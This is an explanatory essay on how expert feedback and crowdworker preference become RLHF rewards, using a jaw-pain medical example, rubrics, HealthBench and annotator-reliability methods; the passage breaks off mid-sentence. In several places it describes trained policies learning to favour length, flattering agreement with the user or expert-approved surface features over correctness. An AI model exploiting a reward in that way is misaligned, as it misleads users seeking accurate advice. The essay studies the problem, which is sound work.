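# Expert feedback and crowdworker preference in reinforcement learning: can the difference be found in the trained model?

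## How expert feedback becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of the models' own answers. Developers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare or score answers, the developer turns their judgments into a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

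Many of the people who judge model answers are crowdworkers, paid raters with no qualification in the field the question comes from. Others are doctors, lawyers, bankers or engineers, and AI developers now spend large sums on their time. *Expert feedback* here means judgments of model answers by people qualified in the relevant field, whether they give comparisons, scores or written criteria. *Crowdworker preference* means crowdworkers' choices between answers. *Lay preference* covers the choices of both crowdworkers and ordinary users.

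A model trained on doctors' judgments may learn to weigh the facts of a case as a doctor would, or it may only learn to write the kind of answer that doctors tend to approve. On many questions, either kind of learning would produce the same text. How much of the experts' judgment can reach the model depends on how their feedback is turned into a reward.

### A question about jaw pain

A 58-year-old who has been carrying boxes upstairs might ask a chatbot which painkiller to take for a jaw that has begun to ache, and mention that they are sweating. Heart attack pain can appear in the jaw, and sweating after exertion makes that explanation more likely.

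The chatbot produces two answers. Answer A is long and sympathetic, explains how jaw muscles tire, and recommends ibuprofen with food. Answer B is two sentences long and says to call an ambulance now.

A doctor would choose B. A rater without medical training might well choose A, which is kinder and fuller and responds to the question the user asked. A *surface preference* is a liking for length, confidence, warmth or formatting regardless of whether the answer is right. If experts and lay raters rank A and B in opposite order, the two answers form a *discordant pair*. Researchers also use that term for a pair in which the correct answer lacks the usual surface features, as B does.

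### From judgments to a reward model

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The developer begins training by drawing two or more answers from the policy for each prompt. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert advises collecting judgments on answers from the current model or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own writing habits and judgments of another family's answers transfer less well.

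A person then rates the answers against each other, usually on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale that ruled out ties. But as Lambert points out, developers generally reduce these ratings to a record of which answer won before they train on them. A doctor who thought answer A could kill the user and a doctor who found answer B slightly tidier would leave the same entry in the data. The record also shows only which answer was judged better, so both may have been wrong.

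One reason Lambert gives for using comparisons is that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This holds for a doctor judging the jaw-pain question, but it is doubtful for a crowdworker. A crowdworker who doesn't know about referred heart pain can't see what is wrong with answer A and can judge the two answers only by how they read.

The developer next trains a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a score. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

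$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". $P$ is the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$, $r(x,y)$ is the score the reward model gives answer $y$, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If nine doctors in ten prefer answer B to answer A, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring B about 2.2 points higher, since the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If six crowdworkers in ten prefer A, the best fit puts A about 0.4 points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model to make the combined probability of people's actual choices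 as high as possible. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

In this procedure, replacing crowdworkers with doctors changes only which answer is labelled "preferred". The label does not record the doctor's reasons, and there is no way to separate the doctor's medical judgment from a liking for tidy lists. This matters because preference data are full of such likings. Lambert lists several that can pass into the final model, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, good openings and agreement with the user. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models built on preferences tend to overfit to length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, which was part of their reason for trying a different kind of reward.

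### From a reward to a changed policy

The last step alters the policy itself. One common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, a study from the health-technology company Optum AI, write the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible in this form:

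$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{r}(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and sampled answers. The answer's reward relative to its group is $\hat{r}(x,y)$, usually calculated by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Answers with above-average rewards get a positive value and become more probable, while those with below-average rewards become less probable.

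The second half of the formula penalizes the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen reference model that is usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. Without this penalty, training can lead the policy to produce odd text that happens to score well.

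The reinforcement learning algorithm works the same way whatever the reward represents. It needs one number per answer, which can come from a reward model trained on crowdworkers' feedback, a reward model trained on doctors' feedback, or a checklist.

### Rubrics: criteria in place of choices

The checklist is how much expert feedback now enters training. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, written for one question or one kind of question, against which an answer is marked. A language model called the *grader* reads the answer and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. (Some papers call the grader a judge or a verifier.) Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, compute the reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

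$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

The rubric has $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between a question with seven criteria and one with twenty.

In their experiments, criteria labelled essential have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, the errors an answer must avoid, have a weight of 0.9 and are worded positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the points by avoiding the error. The table applies these weights to an invented rubric for the jaw-pain question. Answer C is answer B plus one sentence explaining that jaw pain with sweating can be caused by a heart problem.

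| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | 1.0 | not met | met | met |
| Avoids offering a painkiller in place of emergency care | 0.9 | not met | met | met |
| Explains that these symptoms can come from the heart | 0.7 | not met | not met | met |
| Acknowledges the user's worry | 0.3 | met | not met | not met |
| Reward (points earned out of 2.9) | | 0.3 / 2.9 = 0.10 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 |

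If these three answers form one GRPO group, the average reward is 0.55 and the relative values come to about −1.35 for A, +0.31 for B and +1.04 for C. The update makes A less likely, B a little more likely and C a good deal more likely. (Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt, but the arithmetic is the same.)

The weights can determine whether training encourages or discourages an answer. Yang and colleagues weight all criteria equally, adding 1 when an answer meets a positive criterion, subtracting 1 when it commits a listed fault, and averaging over all criteria. Under this rule, using the same list but with the painkiller item rewritten as a fault, A scores 0, B scores 0.25 and C scores 0.5. B's score now equals the group average, so the reward no longer encourages or discourages it, even though B is the answer that would have got the user to hospital.

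Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall in their tests than the fixed weighted sum, but a single mark doesn't show how the grader weighed the criteria. With either method, the policy is trained on the grader's scores rather than directly on the expert's judgment, so if the grader wrongly treats a criterion as met, training rewards a response that fails it.

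A rubric records more of an expert's judgment than a choice between answers does, because it lists what the answer should contain. Projects differ in how much of that judgment comes from experts. For their main training sets, Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items, using reference answers as a stand-in for expert supervision. Yang and colleagues started with physicians' criteria, grouped similar ones by computer, and condensed them into 29 general principles, with domain experts reviewing the groups. A second model then selects the principles that suit each question.

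*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) involved physicians more closely in each item. The researchers took 7,034 medical questions with paired answers from public collections and had three physicians relabel every pair, because the existing labels mostly reflected the judgments of general users. The language model GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to fit the physicians' majority choice. One physician marked wrong or unclear items and missing checks, and a second audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went through another round. In the first round, 75.3% of the rubrics passed, and none needed more than three rounds.

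The work took 111 physicians a total of 632.2 hours and cost $15,172.80, at $24 an hour. They spent a little under five and a half minutes on each question, on average. Physicians can catch errors and omissions at that speed, but they are unlikely to rethink what a good answer would be, so the machine's draft probably shaped much of the final rubrics. It is accurate to call the rubrics physician-verified, but not physician-written.

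### How physicians built HealthBench

The best-known collection of rubrics by medical experts is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 as a public test of how language models handle health questions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It holds 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that HealthBench has a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

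OpenAI created the conversations instead of using records of real patients. It generated some by machine, got others from people trying to make models fail, and selected for difficulty. Some imitate a member of the public and others a health professional. Yang and colleagues list seven themes: emergency referrals, context seeking, responding under uncertainty, global health, health data tasks, expertise-tailored communication and response depth. The jaw-pain question would fall under emergency referrals. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the criteria cover an answer's accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, quality of communication and adherence to instructions.

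Physicians defined the criteria and wrote the rubric for each conversation. A grader based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applies the criteria, and physicians checked its marks against human judgment. That check can be no more reliable than the physicians' agreement with one another. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, mentions a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations, which several training studies use as their test.

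OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the conversations themselves without AI help. Their answers scored below those of the most advanced models, according to National Law Review, which takes this as a sign that the benchmark measures more than memorised knowledge. But the gap may instead arise because a rubric with eleven items favours the most thorough answer, and a doctor typing a reply may leave out points that any doctor would tick on a list. A later companion set, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases drawn from clinicians' own queries, and its scoring corrects for length. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the corrected score, also notes that response length can influence automated evaluations.

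HealthBench was created as a test, but researchers have since used its rubrics as training rewards. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of its conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others, in one version using the physicians' own rubrics as the reward. Yang and colleagues drew their 29 principles from HealthBench. A policy can therefore be trained on one part of HealthBench and tested on another, with criteria from the same group of physicians in both. A higher score then means that the policy's responses better meet those physicians' written criteria. Researchers can't check the responses against health outcomes, because most of the people in the conversations are fictional.

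### Who the experts are

Most expert feedback for commercial models comes through companies that recruit professionals and sell their judgments to AI developers. Mercor is among the largest, and its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI, Handshake and Micro1. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (CNN, February 2026), Gold reported that an analyst at the research firm PitchBook put the market at $17 billion or more. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that demand was greatest for software engineers, followed by experts in finance, medicine and law.

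Gold followed Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford's medical school. Chiao presents a model with situations from her own practice, sometimes phrased as a worried parent would and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. She steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write a rubric and grade the answers against it. The developer then trains the model to earn good grades. Chiao also told Gold that experience with patients brings a gut feeling that goes beyond the history and the lab values. A rubric can include that feeling only to the extent that she can put it into words.

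Pay varies widely. Gold reports that Mercor's experts earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour, and the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure. The physicians who revised rubrics for Lyu and colleagues earned 24 dollars. By August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than 4 million dollars a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), or an average of roughly 130 dollars each. In February Foody had told CNN the figure was more than 1 million.

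The work is also secret. Advisor Perspectives describes heavy non-disclosure agreements that keep contractors from talking about what they do. Lambert observes that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with its full human preference data and the methods behind that data. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a leading commercial model's behaviour to the people who judged its answers. Controlled comparisons have to come mainly from researchers who train smaller models on data they can publish. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used a model with 7 billion parameters.

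### Three models that training could produce

Suppose a developer has finished training on questions like the one about jaw pain. Three quite different policies could have come out.

A policy that follows surface preference gives long, warm, confident answers and takes the user's question at face value. It would recommend ibuprofen. Training on the preferences of raters who could not see what was wrong with answer A would probably produce such a policy.

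An *approval-imitating policy* reproduces features common in expert-approved answers, whether or not they suit the case. Doctors approved calling an ambulance when the user had jaw pain, so this policy recommends emergency care for any jaw pain.

A *grounded policy* gives answers that change with the facts an expert would check. For example, it recommends emergency care when age, exertion and sweating suggest a heart problem, and something else when they do not.

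The second and third policies write the same answer to the original question and earn the same reward, but their answers differ when the case changes. In the first variation below, the user is 24, had a wisdom tooth out two days ago, has jaw pain only when chewing, and again asks for a painkiller. In the second, the user is 58 and sweating after a flight of stairs, but aches between the shoulder blades and asks for a muscle gel instead.

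| Policy | Original case | Tooth removed, aged 24 | Ache in the back, aged 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows surface preference | Long, warm advice on ibuprofen | Long, warm advice on ibuprofen | Long, warm advice on muscle gels |
| Approval-imitating | Call an ambulance | Call an ambulance | Advice on muscle gels |
| Grounded | Call an ambulance | A suitable painkiller, and when to ring the dentist | Call an ambulance |

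The approval-imitating policy sends a dental patient to hospital, and it misses a possible heart attack because the word "jaw" is absent. A policy that had instead learned to recommend an ambulance whenever a user mentions sweating would get both variations right, but it would fail in other cases, such as a user with a fever.

Lyu and colleagues sort questions into three levels of urgency. The middle level covers cases where an important risk remains possible and the answer depends on missing details, so neither a painkiller nor an ambulance should be the immediate recommendation. One example is a user who writes only "my jaw hurts, what should I take?" A grounded policy would ask about sweating, breathlessness and what the user was doing when the pain began, while the other two policies would answer at once, each in its usual way.

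Real policies may not fit any one row. A model might respond to the facts in common emergencies, where the training data held many variations, and give a default response in rare ones. The choice of cases therefore matters as much in testing as in training. The approval-imitating policy would score as high as the grounded one on a test made up only of heart attacks with jaw pain, and the policy that recommends ibuprofen to everyone would do well on a test of sore gums after dental work.

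## What theory says a reward can carry from the judge to the model

A fourth answer to the jaw-pain example, answer D, is sympathetic, explains that jaw pain with sweating can come from the heart, offers no painkiller, and suggests seeing a doctor next week. It meets every criterion on the rubric except the one about emergency services, so it earns 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.9 points. Answer B, which says to call an ambulance now, also earns 1.9. Both get a reward of 0.66, and training encourages both equally.

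Any physician would know that B is the safer answer, but the policy receives one number per answer. A judge's knowledge can therefore affect the policy only through differences between those numbers.

Changing the judges therefore affects the trained model only where the new judges would give different scores. If doctors and crowdworkers would pick the same winner in every pair of sampled answers, their labels are identical, and training on either set produces the same policy, apart from chance variation between runs. This holds even if the doctors chose answers for their medical content and the crowdworkers chose them for their tone.

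### The policy that training aims for

The training objective in the previous section rewards high-scoring answers and penalizes drift from the reference model. For each prompt it has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

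The solution is easier to read as a ratio between two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model writes answer A nine times as often as answer B, and nine doctors in ten prefer B. The reward gap is then about 2.2, and training multiplies the odds of B over A by $e^{2.2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ this factor is about 9, so the trained policy writes A and B equally often. With $\beta = 0.5$ it is about 81, so the policy writes B nine times as often as A. If the reward comes instead from crowdworkers, six in ten of whom prefer A, the policy writes A 13.5 times as often as B with $\beta = 1$ and about 20 times as often with $\beta = 0.5$.

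The same formula gives a theoretical answer to whether the source of the feedback can be found in the trained model. Let $\pi_E$ be a policy trained on experts' rewards $r_E$, and $\pi_C$ a policy trained on crowdworkers' rewards $r_C$, with the same reference model and the same $\beta$. Dividing one solution by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_C(y \mid x)} = r_E(x,y) - r_C(x,y) + c(x)$$

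where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Anyone who can read both policies' probabilities can therefore work out how the two groups' scores differed, though not why.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies a close relative of this case, in which training adds a bonus for randomness instead of a penalty for drift. A policy trained this way reveals far more about its reward than a policy that always takes the best action, because the latter shows only which actions are best.

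In practice the recovery would be less exact, because training usually stops before it reaches the optimum and a neural network cannot set the probability of each answer separately. The calculation also requires two policies that differ only in who judged the answers, and such pairs are rare.

### Noise and bias

A crowdworker can depart from an expert's judgment in two ways. With noise, the crowdworker wants the same thing as the expert but makes random mistakes. With bias, the crowdworker leans consistently towards something else, such as length. A small change to the Bradley–Terry formula describes noise:

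$$P(\text{judge } k \text{ prefers } y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The number $\alpha_k$ is the reliability of judge $k$. At 0 the judge is tossing a coin, and at high values the judge almost never picks the worse answer. A judge with a negative $\alpha_k$ tends to pick the worse one. (Many papers call this number β, which here is the weight on the KL penalty.)

Suppose doctors have a reliability of 1 and crowdworkers 0.5, and both care about the same things. A reward model fitted to the crowdworkers' choices gives every answer half the score that one fitted to the doctors' choices would. In the formula for the trained policy, halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A developer with enough crowdworker data could therefore halve $\beta$ and get the policy that the doctors' choices would have produced.

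GRPO removes most of the difference without any adjustment, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the same relative values even if every reward is halved. But if the reward model's errors are large compared with the gaps between answers, the division magnifies those errors too. Dividing also removes information about stakes, so a question where the wrong answer could kill someone changes the policy about as much as a question about tidy formatting.

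When crowdworkers' errors are only noise, adding more crowdworkers can make up for their lack of expertise. If each independently picks the better answer 60% of the time, the majority vote of 41 crowdworkers is about as accurate as one doctor who is right 90% of the time. When crowdworkers are biased, adding more makes the majority vote less accurate. If each has a 60% chance of preferring the ibuprofen answer, a majority of 41 will choose it about 90% of the time.

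Noise can also become bias if raters err more often on some pairs than on others. Suppose answer X is correct but terse, Y is fluent but has a subtle dosing error, and Z is careless. If raters prefer X to Y 51% of the time, X to Z 55% of the time and Y to Z 95% of the time, the majority is right about every pair. But when every pair gets the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, X wins 106, Y wins 144 and Z wins 50, so Y ranks first despite its dosing error.

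### When the correct answer is usually the longer one

Suppose experts judge 1,000 pairs of answers and always choose the correct one. In 950 of the pairs, the correct answer is also the longer one. A reward model that scores answers only by their length will agree with the experts 95% of the time, and only the other 50 pairs can show that it ignores correctness.

Real experts make mistakes, which makes it harder to detect a reward model that measures length instead of medical quality. If experts mislabel one pair in ten at random, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly on medical grounds would match 90% of their labels, while the one that measures length would match 86%. A developer who sees 86% has little reason to suspect that the model has learned no medicine.

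Suppose crowdworkers who can't follow the medicine always choose the longer answer. Replacing them with error-free doctors would change 50 labels in 1,000. Lyu and colleagues paid their physicians about $2.16 per question. At that rate, 1,000 judgments would cost about $2,160, of which only about $108 would pay for the 50 labels that a word count would have gotten wrong.

Policy training then makes the error worse. The policy learns that long answers score well and writes more of them, including wrong ones, so the link between length and correctness in the 1,000 pairs no longer holds. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, attributes much of the weight that reward models put on length and agreement to the unreliability of human annotators, including gaps in their knowledge. Hiring doctors would close those gaps, but length would still predict the right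 label in 950 of the 1,000 pairs.

Showing the doctors more discordant pairs would be a better use of their time. If the correct answer were the shorter one in half of the pairs, a reward model that measured only length would do no better than chance.

Some statisticians instead give bias its own term in the model. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. FactorBT, from 2019, treats each choice as a mixture of a judgment on the merits and a reaction to irrelevant features, such as an item's position on the screen. BARP, from 2024, gives each judge a fixed bias for or against certain groups of items. A developer could enter length as an irrelevant feature, but the method would still depend on the 50 discordant pairs to separate length from correctness. Someone would also have to decide beforehand that length is irrelevant, and a rater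 who prefers a full explanation is not obviously making a mistake.

### Rewards that fit the same data

If the correct answer were the longer one in all 1,000 pairs, more data of the same kind could not separate the two explanations. Skalse and colleagues call this partial identifiability, meaning that the data narrow the reward to a set of candidates but cannot identify which one is right. The ambiguity is harmless if every candidate leads to the same result in use. For example, adding 5 points to the reward for every answer to a prompt changes neither the comparisons nor the policy. Confusing length with correctness, however, causes harm once the policy writes a long wrong answer.

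In theory, a judge who makes some mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a judge who makes none. If nine in ten doctors prefer the better answer in one pair and six in ten prefer it in another, the gap in reward is evidently wider in the first pair. If the doctors were unanimous on both pairs, their votes would show which answer was better in each but not by how much. This result depends on the mistakes following the Bradley–Terry pattern exactly and on people judging each pair many times.

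Skalse and colleagues proved that when a reward is learned from judgments of expected results and then used in another setting, those judgments leave it almost unconstrained wherever the odds have changed. Suppose a piece of advice leads to recovery in nine patients out of ten and harm in the tenth. One reward function gives 1 for recovery and −9 for harm, and another gives 0 for both, so each averages 0. A doctor who rates the advice by its expected result, before anyone knows what happened to the patient, would rate it the same under either function. But at a clinic where the advice harms half the patients, the first function averages −4 and the second still averages 0. What the model learned about those cases depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others when both fit the data.

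The proof shows that transfer can fail, not that it usually will. It relies on rewards that depend on outcomes, and it treats the world as a simplified decision process with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. In medicine, that would mean asking experts about patients who differ in the relevant facts and in how likely each outcome is.

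### Whether a choice was a mistake

A crowdworker who chooses the ibuprofen answer produces the same label whether they wanted the user to get correct advice and failed to see the danger, or mainly wanted the user to feel heard, in which case the choice was a good one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A person's choices therefore fit three theories equally well: the person wants exactly what they chose and is perfectly rational, the person wants the opposite and always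 picks the worst way to get it, or the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

Most people would reject the last two theories as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule them out. These degenerate theories are among the simplest, because a realistic account of human goals and biases takes longer to write down. For any realistic account, there is also another of about the same complexity with the goals reversed. (They call this part of the argument semi-formal, since it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity.) To choose among the theories, an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation cannot supply.

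Developers make such assumptions whenever they hire doctors. They assume that a doctor who chooses the ambulance answer is responding to the medical facts, and that a crowdworker who chooses ibuprofen has made an error. This is hard to dispute for a possible heart attack. It is less clear that patients are wrong to prefer a reassuring tone if doctors prefer a brisk one.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labels that extend the designer's own judgment, labels that provide evidence about some matter, and labels that carry authority in their own right. It treats the labels in Anthropic's early RLHF work as evidence. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues. A doctor's label should count for more than a patient's as evidence about medicine, but if labels carry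 authority, a patient may have the better claim to decide whether an explanation was clear.

### Estimating who the experts are

A developer with a mixed pool of judges may not know which of them are reliable on which questions. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) describes this problem in RLHF. It defines expertise as the ability to judge reliably according to one's underlying preferences, which can vary with the pair being judged. All the judges share one true reward, so an expert in this model is a judge whose choices are less noisy.

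They tested the idea on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk, with four artificial teachers, each with a different specialism. The trained agents scored 396 on the pole and 259 on walking when the algorithm asked a random teacher about each pair, and 756 and 890 when it always asked the teacher with the most expertise. The pole results varied so much over five runs that the gain there is uncertain, but the gain on walking was large and steady. The researchers told the algorithm which teacher was best for each question, and they acknowledge that nobody can do this with real people.

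Later work looks at which teacher to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that asking a comparatively irrational teacher is often more informative, which fits the point that mistakes can reveal the size of a gap. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms that decide when to ask and whom, and reports that they did better than the baselines on paper recommendation and COVID-19 vaccine testing.

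Other researchers estimate reliability from the judgments themselves. The usual procedure starts with rough scores for the answers and rates each judge by how well their choices fit those scores. It then recalculates the scores, giving the better-rated judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Shejole and colleagues do this without using questions with known answers. They have to set the scale of the scores by convention, because doubling every score and halving every judge's reliability leaves the predictions unchanged.

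A more dangerous form of the same symmetry reverses the sign of every score and every reliability, which leaves the predictions unchanged but ranks the best answers as the worst. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) settles the direction by starting with equal trust in everyone, so that the majority decides. In simulations with three reliable judges and one hostile judge, who consistently favoured the worse option, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable judge and three hostile ones, it failed in all 200. In a wider test of ten-judge panels, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable judges outnumbered hostile ones, and did little better than chance when the two groups were equal.

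Crowdworkers who share a preference for longer answers aren't saboteurs, and they agree with doctors on most pairs, but the procedure can still underrate a doctor. Suppose one doctor and ten crowdworkers label the 1,000 pairs from the length example, and the crowdworkers always choose the longer answer. The first round of scores will mostly follow length. Each crowdworker's choices match those scores on all 1,000 pairs, and the doctor's match on 950. The procedure would therefore rate the doctor, the only judge with medical knowledge, as the least reliable and give the doctor's choices the least weight.

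*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) states the assumptions behind this kind of method. More than half of the judges must share one idea of good behaviour, and the judges' errors must be independent. With simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, the method usually beat a majority vote when the users' error rates varied widely. It can also flag a minority whose answers differ consistently from everyone else's. That minority might be the doctors or people with an unusual taste, and the pattern of votes does not distinguish between them.

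Having only two options makes the problem harder. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's expertise while fine-tuning a language model on questions with a fixed list of answers. It uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the labels without a reward, and treats an unreliable annotator as someone who sometimes guesses at random. On three sets of real crowd labels, with pools the researchers had built from the most and least accurate annotators, the method beat the best alternative by 2.9 points on average. With five options, poor annotators spread their errors over four wrong answers, so a lone expert can stand out. A comparison between two answers has only one wrong choice, so everyone who errs picks the same answer.

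Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models trained from preferences. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025) and *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) both estimate annotators' reliability and give more weight to labels that seem trustworthy. The earlier paper aims to recover the "underlying consensus", which is sensible when disagreement is noise. But when most raters share a preference for a surface feature, the consensus is that preference.

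Information from outside the votes can break the circle. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method, uses questions with known answers to set its first estimates of reliability. Hosseini and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Czempin and others that learns how expertise varies with context and checks its progress against a small set of trusted labels. A medical licence is also outside information. A developer who knows which judges are doctors can give their labels more weight on medical questions from the start, on the normative assumption that doctors are the right people to ask.

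### Selecting knowledge the model already has

The reward may not need to carry this much information. Language models are trained on a great deal of medical text during pretraining, the earlier stage in which they learn to predict text. If a model has already learned about referred heart pain, the reward only has to train it to use that knowledge when a user asks for a painkiller, and a few well-chosen scores might be enough.

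The small amount of information in the judges' feedback supports this view. A comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, so the 7,034 comparisons that Lyu and colleagues collected from their physicians carry less than 900 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph of plain text. A rubric score can carry somewhat more, because it takes more than two values, but neither carries enough to teach a model medicine. Choosing between tendencies the model already has takes much less information. If the judges never erred and each comparison ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 comparisons could single out one rule from about a million.

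The formula for the trained policy also implies that training can raise the probability only of answers the reference model could already write. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

If this view is right, the doctors' scores could lead the policy to use sound medical judgment it already had, without teaching it any of their own. Crowdworkers' scores could sometimes have the same effect, since even a noisy preference for correct answers would favour the same knowledge, given enough data.

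The first limit on selection is practical, because a score can reward a good answer only if the model produces one during training. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. If the model recommends an ambulance in one answer out of ten, the chance that at least one of the 16 will recommend it is about 81%. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is under 2%, and most groups will contain no such answer for the doctor's judgment to reward.

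The scores must also distinguish the tendency the developer wants from others that can produce the same answer. A model that has read medical textbooks can reason from a patient's symptoms to a likely cause. It can also repeat the advice to call an ambulance, which it has read on thousands of web pages that mention jaw pain. Both tendencies receive the same reward on the original jaw-pain prompt, and only variations such as the dental case can separate them. Without such variations, the balance between the two depends on which was stronger after pretraining and which is easier to strengthen in training.

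## Studies in which experts and lay raters judge the same answers

Replacing lay raters with experts matters only where the experts would score answers differently, so researchers have had both groups judge the same answers and counted how often they disagree. Experts also disagree with one another, so this count has to be compared with the rate of disagreement among experts. If two doctors pick the same answer 70% of the time, and a doctor and a crowdworker do so 62% of the time, then at most 8 of the 38 percentage points of disagreement reflect a difference between the groups.

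### Physicians relabel medical answers

Lyu and colleagues made this comparison by having three physicians relabel 7,034 pairs of medical answers. GPT-5.1 had selected these from a pool of 103,575 pairs, each already labelled with the answer someone preferred. The pool came from HelpSteer3-Preference, a published collection of human preferences, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

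As Lyu and colleagues report, all three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairings of physicians agrees. The average agreement between any two physicians was therefore

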